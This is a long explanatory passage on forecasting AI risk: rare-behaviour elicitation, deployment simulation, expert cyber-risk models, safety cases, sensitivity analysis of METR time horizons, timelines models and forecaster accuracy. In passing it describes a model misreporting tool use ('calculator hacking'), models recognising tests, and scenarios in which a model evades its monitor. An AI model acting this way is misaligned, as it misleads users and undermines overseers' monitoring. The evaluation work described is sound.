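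In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use these probabilities to forecast what will happen in a larger deployment. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme queries than a small test does.

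To estimate how extreme, the researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. The theory says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, for which the highest scores follow a straight line:

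ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score above ψ. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to a larger n.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. If the evaluators sampled each query once, they would almost certainly see no failures. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

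The researchers tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used an AI model to write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. But the average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by a very wide margin. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

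These results support rough forecasts over two or three orders of magnitude. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion spans six, and the researchers did not check the method at that scale because of the cost. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses all other wordings of the same instructions. Test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the experiments did not cover attackers who adapt to the model.

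Angell and colleagues avoided relying on a single sentence. They sampled from an altered, less safe version of the model and reweighted the results to match the original, which let them estimate harm rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates for 30% of a set of paraphrased requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. They tested these predictions on unseen queries rather than on a much larger deployment, and the method requires access to the model's internal weights.

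### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests more like real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has the new model write a replacement. AI graders count the failures, and the company repeats the count on real traffic after release. Models are also less likely to recognise these simulations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, while it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

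In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the predicted and real rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Across several releases, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of the large errors to differences between simulated and real tools, which engineers may be able to fix.

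The method did not clearly beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories. But it was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a safety forecast is most useful when rates change.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites this limit as a reason to search for rare, severe behaviour directly. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

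### Modelling the path to harm

Some harms, such as a major cyberattack, depend on people and institutions as well as on the model, and no test of the model alone can measure their frequency. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the path to such a harm into steps, ask experts about each step and combine the answers by simulation. For cyberattacks they use four factors:

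annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of their models covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The attackers break in, copy confidential files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The chance of success is the product of the chances for each necessary step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The model starts from a baseline without useful AI help, which includes these inputs:

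| Step | Low (5%) | Best guess | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' code on the victim's computers | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator-level control | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 75% | 90% | 95% |

Multiplying the three best guesses gives 32%. The three low values give 4% and the three high values 77%. These extremes are rare in a simulation because a random draw seldom produces three low or three high values together. They would be more common if the steps shared a cause, such as unusually weak defences.

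To add the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons and revised their answers.

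A computer program combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation many times with random inputs. In each round it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from curves fitted to that expert's estimates, and calculates the annual damage. The resulting distribution reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among the experts.

In the ransomware model from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the expected (mean) damage was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few very high outcomes pulled it up. The spread of outcomes grew as the assumed AI became more capable. The researchers also had an AI model play five cybersecurity experts. In some cases, the increase in risk based on the human estimates was more than ten times larger than the increase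 based on the AI's estimates. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The researchers also tested whether expert review catches bad inputs. They replaced the three baseline estimates in the table with false ones and invented reasons to match, and a reviewer objected to all three. For example, they had raised the best guess for the first step from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. But he knew that the model might contain false values, and one person's review can catch gross errors without showing that the remaining numbers are right.

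The methodology has two weaknesses that could make it understate risk. The experts estimate averages, so the simulation probably misses some of the damage from very rare, very large attacks. The models also assume that benchmark results are accurate. If testers failed to elicit an AI system's full capabilities, every risk model that used their results would produce estimates that are too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this error, if they included it, would affect the results more than any other input.

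### How confident is a safety case?

A **safety case** lays out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The main claim might be that a model is safe enough to release as a coding assistant. The safety case divides this into smaller claims, such as "the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack", and explains how the evidence supports each one. That evidence can include a failure bound or a risk model.

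One way to express confidence in the top claim is to give each smaller claim a probability and combine the probabilities. If the argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the top claim is about 60% likely. To reach 95% overall, each would have to be about 99.5% likely. If the claims are each 95% likely but not independent, the top claim's probability could be anywhere from 50% (if no two claims fail together) to 95% (if they all fail together). A single figure therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how the claims are related, which readers may never see.

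The figure also leaves out doubt about the argument itself. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but reviewers see a 1% chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake. If the chance of catastrophe given such a mistake is one in 100, the overall chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. An analyst can include this doubt, but the total then depends almost entirely on guesses about how likely a mistake is and how likely a catastrophe would be if there is one. A one-word rating such as Anthropic's "low" also doesn't separate the risk estimated in the argument from doubt about the argument.

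Feakins and colleagues find gaps of this kind in published work on AI safety cases. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object that in many such cases, a system is considered safe because its developer found no problems at the end of development. In aviation, the case for safety also draws on design decisions made throughout development. Without this earlier safety work, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

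Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, responds to the objection by judging the argument separately from any probability. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the people making the argument have looked hard for defeaters (reasons it could be wrong) and found none left that would change the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes three views of a case: a positive view, a negative view and a view of the remaining risk.

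For the 10,000 clean trials, the positive view covers whether the evidence and reasoning support a bound of 300 failures in a million. The negative view covers possible defeaters, such as repeated prompts, careless graders or a model that recognised the test. Whoever makes the case must answer each defeater, change the claim or record the remaining doubt. Someone then has to decide whether to accept that doubt, for example about the 1% of uses that the test left out. The case can still include probabilities, but a high probability cannot make up for an unanswered defeater.

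Barrett and colleagues add a search for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but may be true enough for the decision, such as the rule of three's assumption that trials are independent. They tried their approach on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code, and found that the analysis changed the system and the decision as well as the argument. They did not test whether the approach improves real decision-makers' judgement. It also relies on people thinking of the right defeaters, and listing the ones they answered does not reveal any they missed.

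## What happens to a projection when its assumptions get worse?

The simplest test of a projection is to make one assumption less favourable, keep the others fixed and recalculate. Stronger methods change many assumptions at once, drop some, or work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

### Changing one assumption at a time

METR's March 2026 note on its own time-horizon model is one such study. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was unusually sensitive to modelling choices.

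| Change to the calculation | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (base case) | 12 hours |
| Use private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes (40% lower) |
| Fit a different curve | As low as 7.8 hours (up to 35% lower) |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10.2 to 10.8 hours (10 to 15% lower) |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 8.4 hours (30% lower, with 0 to 60% possible) |

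The first change removes the 34 tasks that METR has made public. Most models' horizons change by only 5 to 10% without them. The large drop for Opus 4.6 comes mainly from four machine-learning research tasks. It succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts at these tasks, compared with 0 to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

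METR compared the alternative curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which puts Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours. Its accuracy is a good reason to take the lower estimates seriously.

The error in task lengths is harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest task lengths in the data are probably partly overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR could not remove the errors, so it added more, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a data set with none. When it added about as much error as the data already contained, the horizon rose by anywhere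 from zero to 150%. Reversing a 150% increase takes a 60% reduction, so the corrected horizon could be anywhere from zero to 60% lower.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones deserve more work. METR concluded that the choice of tasks matters most, and its confidence interval already allows for that choice.

But the method covers only assumptions that the analyst has noticed. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program included a regularisation penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. An analyst who varied each intended assumption in turn would not have found this mistake. When METR corrected it, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, which is more than the effect of capping task lengths.

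### Changing several assumptions together

The table also doesn't show what happens if two of the changes are right. If a different curve lowers the horizon by 35% and the correction for task lengths lowers it by 30%, applying both gives:

12 × 0.65 × 0.70 ≈ 5.5 hours

The projected horizon would still meet a customer's seven-hour requirement after either change alone (7.8 or 8.4 hours), but not after both.

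Multiplying the two reductions may be wrong, however, because it assumes that the second change removes the same share whatever the first one did. METR tested this by applying the correction for task lengths to several curves:

| Curve | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
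| Success rate never above 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival statistics | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The correction for task lengths takes 36% off the standard estimate but only 6% off the estimate with a common slope. If it had taken 36% off both, the common-slope estimate would have fallen to about 5.3 hours, but METR got 7.9. This is probably because errors in task lengths flatten the fitted curve and a common slope already prevents most of the flattening, so the two changes largely correct the same distortion. When METR also leaves out the public tasks, its estimates fall to between 5.2 and 5.6 hours. METR warns against relying on the exact figures because the correction for task lengths is so uncertain.

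Assumptions can also reinforce each other, or fail for the same reason. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Management of Uncertainty in Safety Cases and the Role of Risk* (2004), the proceedings of a workshop on radioactive waste, gives the example of radioactive substances whose solubility depends on the chemistry of the surrounding water. An analyst who varies solubility and water chemistry separately will calculate combinations that cannot occur and may miss some that can. The workshop advised modelling the common cause and deriving the other values from it. Bank stress tests similarly worsen unemployment and house prices in the same scenario. For AI, a much larger training run might make a model both more capable and better at recognising tests, so a pessimistic case should include both effects.

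### Are the changes pessimistic for the claim?

Every change in the table lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, so none of them tests a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous. A pessimistic test of that claim would raise the horizon by using the top of the confidence interval (66 hours), better elicitation, or the correction for failed human attempts. That correction would put Opus 4.6 at 15 to 18 hours, but METR's study did not include it because it would have required a different kind of model.

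The same changes in assumptions can lower a model's 50% horizon and raise its 80% horizon. METR found that alternative curves raise the 80% horizon of recent models by up to 100%, and that correcting for errors in task lengths might add about another 20%. Some safety arguments rely on a model being unreliable, as METR's did when it judged that OpenAI's models could not survive on their own while law enforcement pursued them. These changes weaken such arguments because they suggest that the model is more dependable on shorter tasks.

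### Global sensitivity analysis

When a projection has many uncertain assumptions, testing a few combinations of them leaves most of the possibilities unexamined. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and his colleague Paola Annoni illustrated this with geometry in 2010. If each assumption can vary over a range, the possible combinations fill a box with one dimension per assumption. Changing one assumption at a time from the centre reaches only points within the largest ball that fits inside the box. That ball fills 79% of the box when there are two assumptions, but only 0.25% when there are ten.

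Changing one assumption at a time can miss harm that occurs only when two assumptions fail together. Suppose harm occurs only if a model can carry out an attack and a monitor fails to notice. The base case assumes that the model cannot carry out the attack and that the monitor works. Changing either assumption alone produces no harm, so an analyst who stops there will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

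Global sensitivity analysis, which Saltelli helped to develop, varies all the assumptions at once across their whole ranges, usually at random, and then works out how much of the variation in the result is due to each. For an assumption X and a result Y, the first-order index is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much the average result moves as X changes, while the other assumptions vary freely. A second figure, the total-effect index, is the share of the variation that would remain on average if the analyst knew every assumption except X. The gap between the two indices is due to interactions between X and the other assumptions.

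If the model and the monitor in the example each have an independent 50% chance of being in the dangerous state, harm occurs a quarter of the time. Each assumption has a first-order index of one third and a total-effect index of two thirds. The remaining third of the variation comes from the interaction between the two assumptions. Changing one assumption at a time could not detect this interaction.

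The indices depend on the probabilities the analyst enters. Participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's workshop warned that unrealistically broad inputs or ignored correlations can produce extreme results that mean nothing for safety. Broad inputs can also make a danger look smaller, which the participants called **risk dilution**. Suppose a repository will leak for 100 years at some unknown time in the next 10,000. Anyone alive during the leak receives one unit of radiation a year, but the expected dose in any given year is only 0.01 units. If the analyst becomes less sure of the timing and spreads the leak over 100,000 years, the expected dose falls to 0.001 units. The added uncertainty makes the reported annual risk ten times lower, even though people alive during the leak would still receive one unit a year.

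The workshop suggested comparing the highest expected dose in any year with the average of each simulation's highest dose. A forecast of dangerous AI capabilities has the same problem if it reports only the risk for each year, because each year appears safer when the forecaster knows less about when the danger will arrive.

### Bounds that need few assumptions

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that analysts should first work out what the data imply with as few assumptions as possible, and then show how each added assumption narrows the range of possible conclusions. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that are harder to believe, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

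In the earlier example, a model passes 10,000 independent trials in a test that omits 1% of real use. The rule of three puts the failure rate in the tested uses at no more than 300 per million. The omitted uses have no data, so their failure rate could be anything from zero to 100%. The upper bound for all uses is therefore about 10,300 failures per million, of which 10,000 come from the untested 1%.

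If the analyst assumes that the failure rate in the omitted uses is at most ten times the bound for the tested ones, the overall bound drops by a factor of about 30, to about 330 per million. Readers can decide whether they believe the assumption.

A bound of this kind covers every combination of values that the remaining assumptions allow, so no interaction among those values can push the result outside it. It doesn't show which values are likely, and the remaining assumptions can still be wrong. Here, the analyst still assumes that the trials were independent and that the graders noticed every failure. The approach is also of little use for projecting capability, because past scores can't give an upper bound on next year's scores without some assumption about the pace of progress.

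### The break-even point

A break-even analysis starts from the conclusion and finds how bad an assumption would have to be to overturn it. For example, a developer might claim that for six months its best model will stay below 30 hours, the invented threshold at which a model becomes dangerous. If the model's horizon starts at 12 hours, it has to double 1.32 times to reach the threshold. The claim fails if the doubling time is shorter than 6/1.32, or about 4.5 months.

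The starting horizon is uncertain too, so the calculation gives a different break-even point for each starting value:

| Starting horizon | The claim fails if the doubling time is under |
|---|---|
| 7.6 hours (corrected for errors in task lengths) | 3.0 months |
| 12 hours (base case) | 4.5 months |
| 17.6 hours (47% higher, for failed human attempts) | 7.8 months |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | Already false |

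METR estimates a doubling time of about seven months for the long-run trend, 4.3 months for models released since 2023, and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. If the projection starts from the base case, the claim holds with the long-run trend but fails with either of the faster ones. If it starts from 17.6 hours, the claim fails with all three. The table shows how the two assumptions interact, and readers can use it without agreeing on how likely each value is.

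A break-even analysis does not provide that likelihood, and it is hard to present with more than two or three assumptions. It also requires a threshold, which METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not give.

### How nuclear-waste assessments separate their scenarios

The designers of a repository for radioactive waste have to argue that it will stay safe for thousands of years, or even a million. They rely on several barriers, such as the waste container, the clay or concrete around it, and the rock. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, countries commonly sort the possible futures into classes and report them separately:

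- **The expected course.** The barriers age as predicted, and the climate changes as expected.
- **Less likely courses.** Something disturbs the repository or a barrier works less well than planned. Some countries put very unlikely events in a class of their own.
- **"What if" cases.** The analysts suppose that something happens, without giving it a probability, to learn how the system would behave.

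Most regulations also treat accidental human intrusion, such as drilling into the waste, separately.

The French waste agency Andra used the second class systematically. It listed what each part of the repository was supposed to do, such as protecting the waste packages, then listed the ways each could fail and judged their relative likelihood. SKB, the Swedish company responsible for nuclear waste, has calculated what would happen if a dam built near one of its repositories increased the flow of water through the repository. Four times the flow roughly doubles the highest annual dose, from 0.0056 to 0.012 millisieverts, and ten times the flow raises it to 0.019. The dose therefore rises more slowly than the flow, which a reader could not learn from a single pessimistic figure.

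Regulators can set a different limit for each class of scenario. A German proposal presented at the 2004 workshop would have allowed 0.1 millisieverts a year in likely scenarios and 1 millisievert in less likely ones. Advisers to the German environment ministry objected to methods that let a low probability offset a severe outcome. Keeping the classes separate makes such averaging visible. SKB still reports separate results for its main scenario, its less probable scenarios and a "residual" group, which analysts study regardless of probability.

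An AI developer could adopt the same structure. For a model that another AI system monitors, the expected course might assume that capability follows the trend and the monitor performs as it did in tests. A degraded-barrier case could assume that the monitor misses half of sabotage attempts, and a "what if" case that the model evades it completely. The "what if" case would show whether anything else stands between the model and serious harm, even if nobody can say how likely evasion is. Workshop participants did not agree on whether removing barriers one by one supports a safety case, but they found "what if" cases useful for understanding a system.

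The workshop's warning about the word "conservative" also applies to AI projections, because an assumption can be conservative for one process and optimistic for a competing one.

Other parts of the practice do not transfer well to AI. Spent fuel becomes less hazardous as it decays, while AI models become more capable with each release. Much of the physics of spent fuel is well understood, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how their safeguards will fail. Waste also doesn't adapt to the rock that contains it, whereas a capable model might learn to avoid its monitor, which could make several safeguards fail together. Finally, AI has no agreed equivalent of a radiation dose limit.

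Nuclear-waste rules generally exclude deliberate intrusion as well, but an AI developer cannot leave out people who try to defeat the safeguards, because they are among the main sources of risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have historically treated safety and security as separate fields, each with its own kind of case, but a scenario analysis for AI would need to cover both.

### The AI Futures timelines model

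A forecast of when AI will automate programming shows how much can depend on one poorly known parameter. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a new version of its model. The *AI Futures Model* estimates when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.

The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the horizon assumed necessary for an Automated Coder. From this it derives how much **effective compute**, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, is needed. It then calculates when a leading company will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's own contribution to research. Running the model many times with different parameter values gives a range of dates.

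One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. If the next doubling takes an amount of effort D and the factor is g, the effort for n doublings is:

D × (1 − g^n) / (1 − g)

When g is 1, every doubling takes the same effort, and the total is n × D. When g is below 1, each doubling takes less effort than the last, and the total never exceeds D/(1 − g), so the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of effort. This is called superexponential growth.

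A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the date is. Suppose the horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes five months, and effort grows steadily with time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, wonders whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. The time to reach each, in working hours, would be:

| Growth factor | One working month | 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
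| 0.9 | 27 months | 42 months |
| 1.0 | 37 months | 88 months |
| 1.1 | 51 months | 218 months |

Raising the growth factor from 0.9 to 1.1 adds two years with the lower requirement and almost 15 with the higher one. An analyst who tested the factor with only the lower requirement would greatly underestimate its importance.

The authors prefer superexponential growth on theoretical grounds. They expect AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite, and steady doubling can never produce an infinite horizon. They also say that many of the parameters are intuitive guesses. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doubling and kept his other parameters fixed, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034, five years later than in his preferred version. With a doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030. He was unsure whether the other parameters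 should stay fixed, because someone who believes in steady doubling may also interpret long horizons differently and so require a different horizon for the Automated Coder. Changing one assumption at a time has this weakness even when the analyst is aware of it.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, criticises the model on this point. Kwa reports that changing the growth factor alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he doubts that anyone can measure this factor well enough, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. His own model has eight parameters instead of 33. It relates effective compute directly to the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, without using the time horizon. Its median date for automating 99% of that work is in 2032.

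Kwa also ran a sensitivity analysis, in which he fixed each parameter in turn at different values while the others varied at random. The two that mattered most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient AI must become to automate further work. The second alone pushes the median date into 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. This threshold is useful because readers can compare it with their own estimate.

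The simpler model is easier to check, but it is stable partly because Kwa assumed there would be no superexponential growth, so his sensitivity analysis cannot show the effect of such growth. He calls this assumption conservative, which is right if the worry is predicting automation too early. A government that wants to be ready for early automation would need to test the opposite assumption. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, describes his parameters as educated guesses, and thinks the model probably can't be tested against past data because AI automated so little research before 2025.

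In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project accepted much of the criticism. It acknowledged that disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions", and added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, which would put the Automated Coder about 21 months away.

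This removes the growth factor from the simple calculation, but the starting point is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. If uplift starts there and his other estimates stay the same, the Automated Coder would take about 44 months instead of 21. That range is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, but it comes from varying only one of the three inputs.

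All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The full versions of the methods also use the same projections of computing power and staff, so an error in those would move all three dates in the same direction.

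## How accurate have AI projections been?

Several groups have compared AI forecasts made since 2022 with the outcomes.

### How to score a projection

The error of a point estimate can look larger or smaller depending on the units. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, covers a survey of 421 people by the newsletter AI Digest. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was too low by $14.4 billion, or by a factor of 1.9. The factor is usually more informative for quantities that grow exponentially. For a benchmark with a maximum of 100%, it can be clearer to say how many months early or late the forecast was.

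About 80% of outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals. If far fewer do, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

Probabilities need a different measure, and the usual one is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. AI Digest's survey included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were by the end of 2025:

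| Risk rating | Median forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than a coin toss, although the median forecaster favored the correct outcome on two of the three questions. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

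A good Brier score requires resolution as well as calibration. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes resolution as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to those that don't. Someone who gives 30% to every event, in a set where 30% of the events happen, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

A conditional projection can be scored only if someone can check whether its condition was met. If the condition fails, the projection is neither right nor wrong, so prediction markets have to refund the stakes, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. The condition also has to be specific. METR's April 2026 bound for OpenAI's models excluded exceptional algorithmic breakthroughs, so if a model had exceeded the bound, readers would have had to agree on whether such a breakthrough had occurred before scoring the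 bound.

Sound assumptions don't guarantee an accurate conclusion. In 2020, Cotra projected when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, based on the growth of computing power and five guesses at how much of it AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her disputed assumptions held up, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. That estimate of her error relies on newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

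### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

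| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
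| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Todd's forecast was already 62 percentage points too low three months before the forecast period ended, though he had been more optimistic than most. He had expected a score of 97% in 2030, so progress was more than three years ahead of his forecast.

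Changes to the test may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Even if every one of those errors had made a problem impossible to pass, a model that scores 94% on the corrected test would have scored about 55% on the old one, still far above 32%.

Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd considers their error small. He writes that someone who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A threefold delay matters little to a government preparing for the 2030s, but a customer who has to choose software for next year could lose a lot of money because of it.

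Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was probably not true even at Anthropic. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post begun with the expectation of mocking it, judged it too simple but not far wrong.

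### Results from forecasting panels

Todd chose his examples after the fact. Panels provide a better test because the organisers fix the questions in advance and score everyone on the same ones. The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. On four AI questions, about three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If each is treated as a yes-or-no question, the group figures imply Brier scores of 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts.

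Those scores look poor partly because they cover only surprising outcomes. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Although they underestimated AI, they were too optimistic about some other technologies. For example, experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The typical forecaster in the tournament failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but it did not clearly beat the program. The institute also found no consistent link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the risk of human extinction, so a good record on benchmarks is little help in choosing whose long-term warnings to believe.

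The institute's newer panel, LEAP, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. With so few problems, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 58%.

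LEAP also shows how a long deadline can hide a large error. In August and September 2025, it surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics (*Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved one about a year later. The forecast still gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, because the score doesn't penalize expecting the event much later.

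AI Digest's survey shows a less one-sided picture:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
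| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
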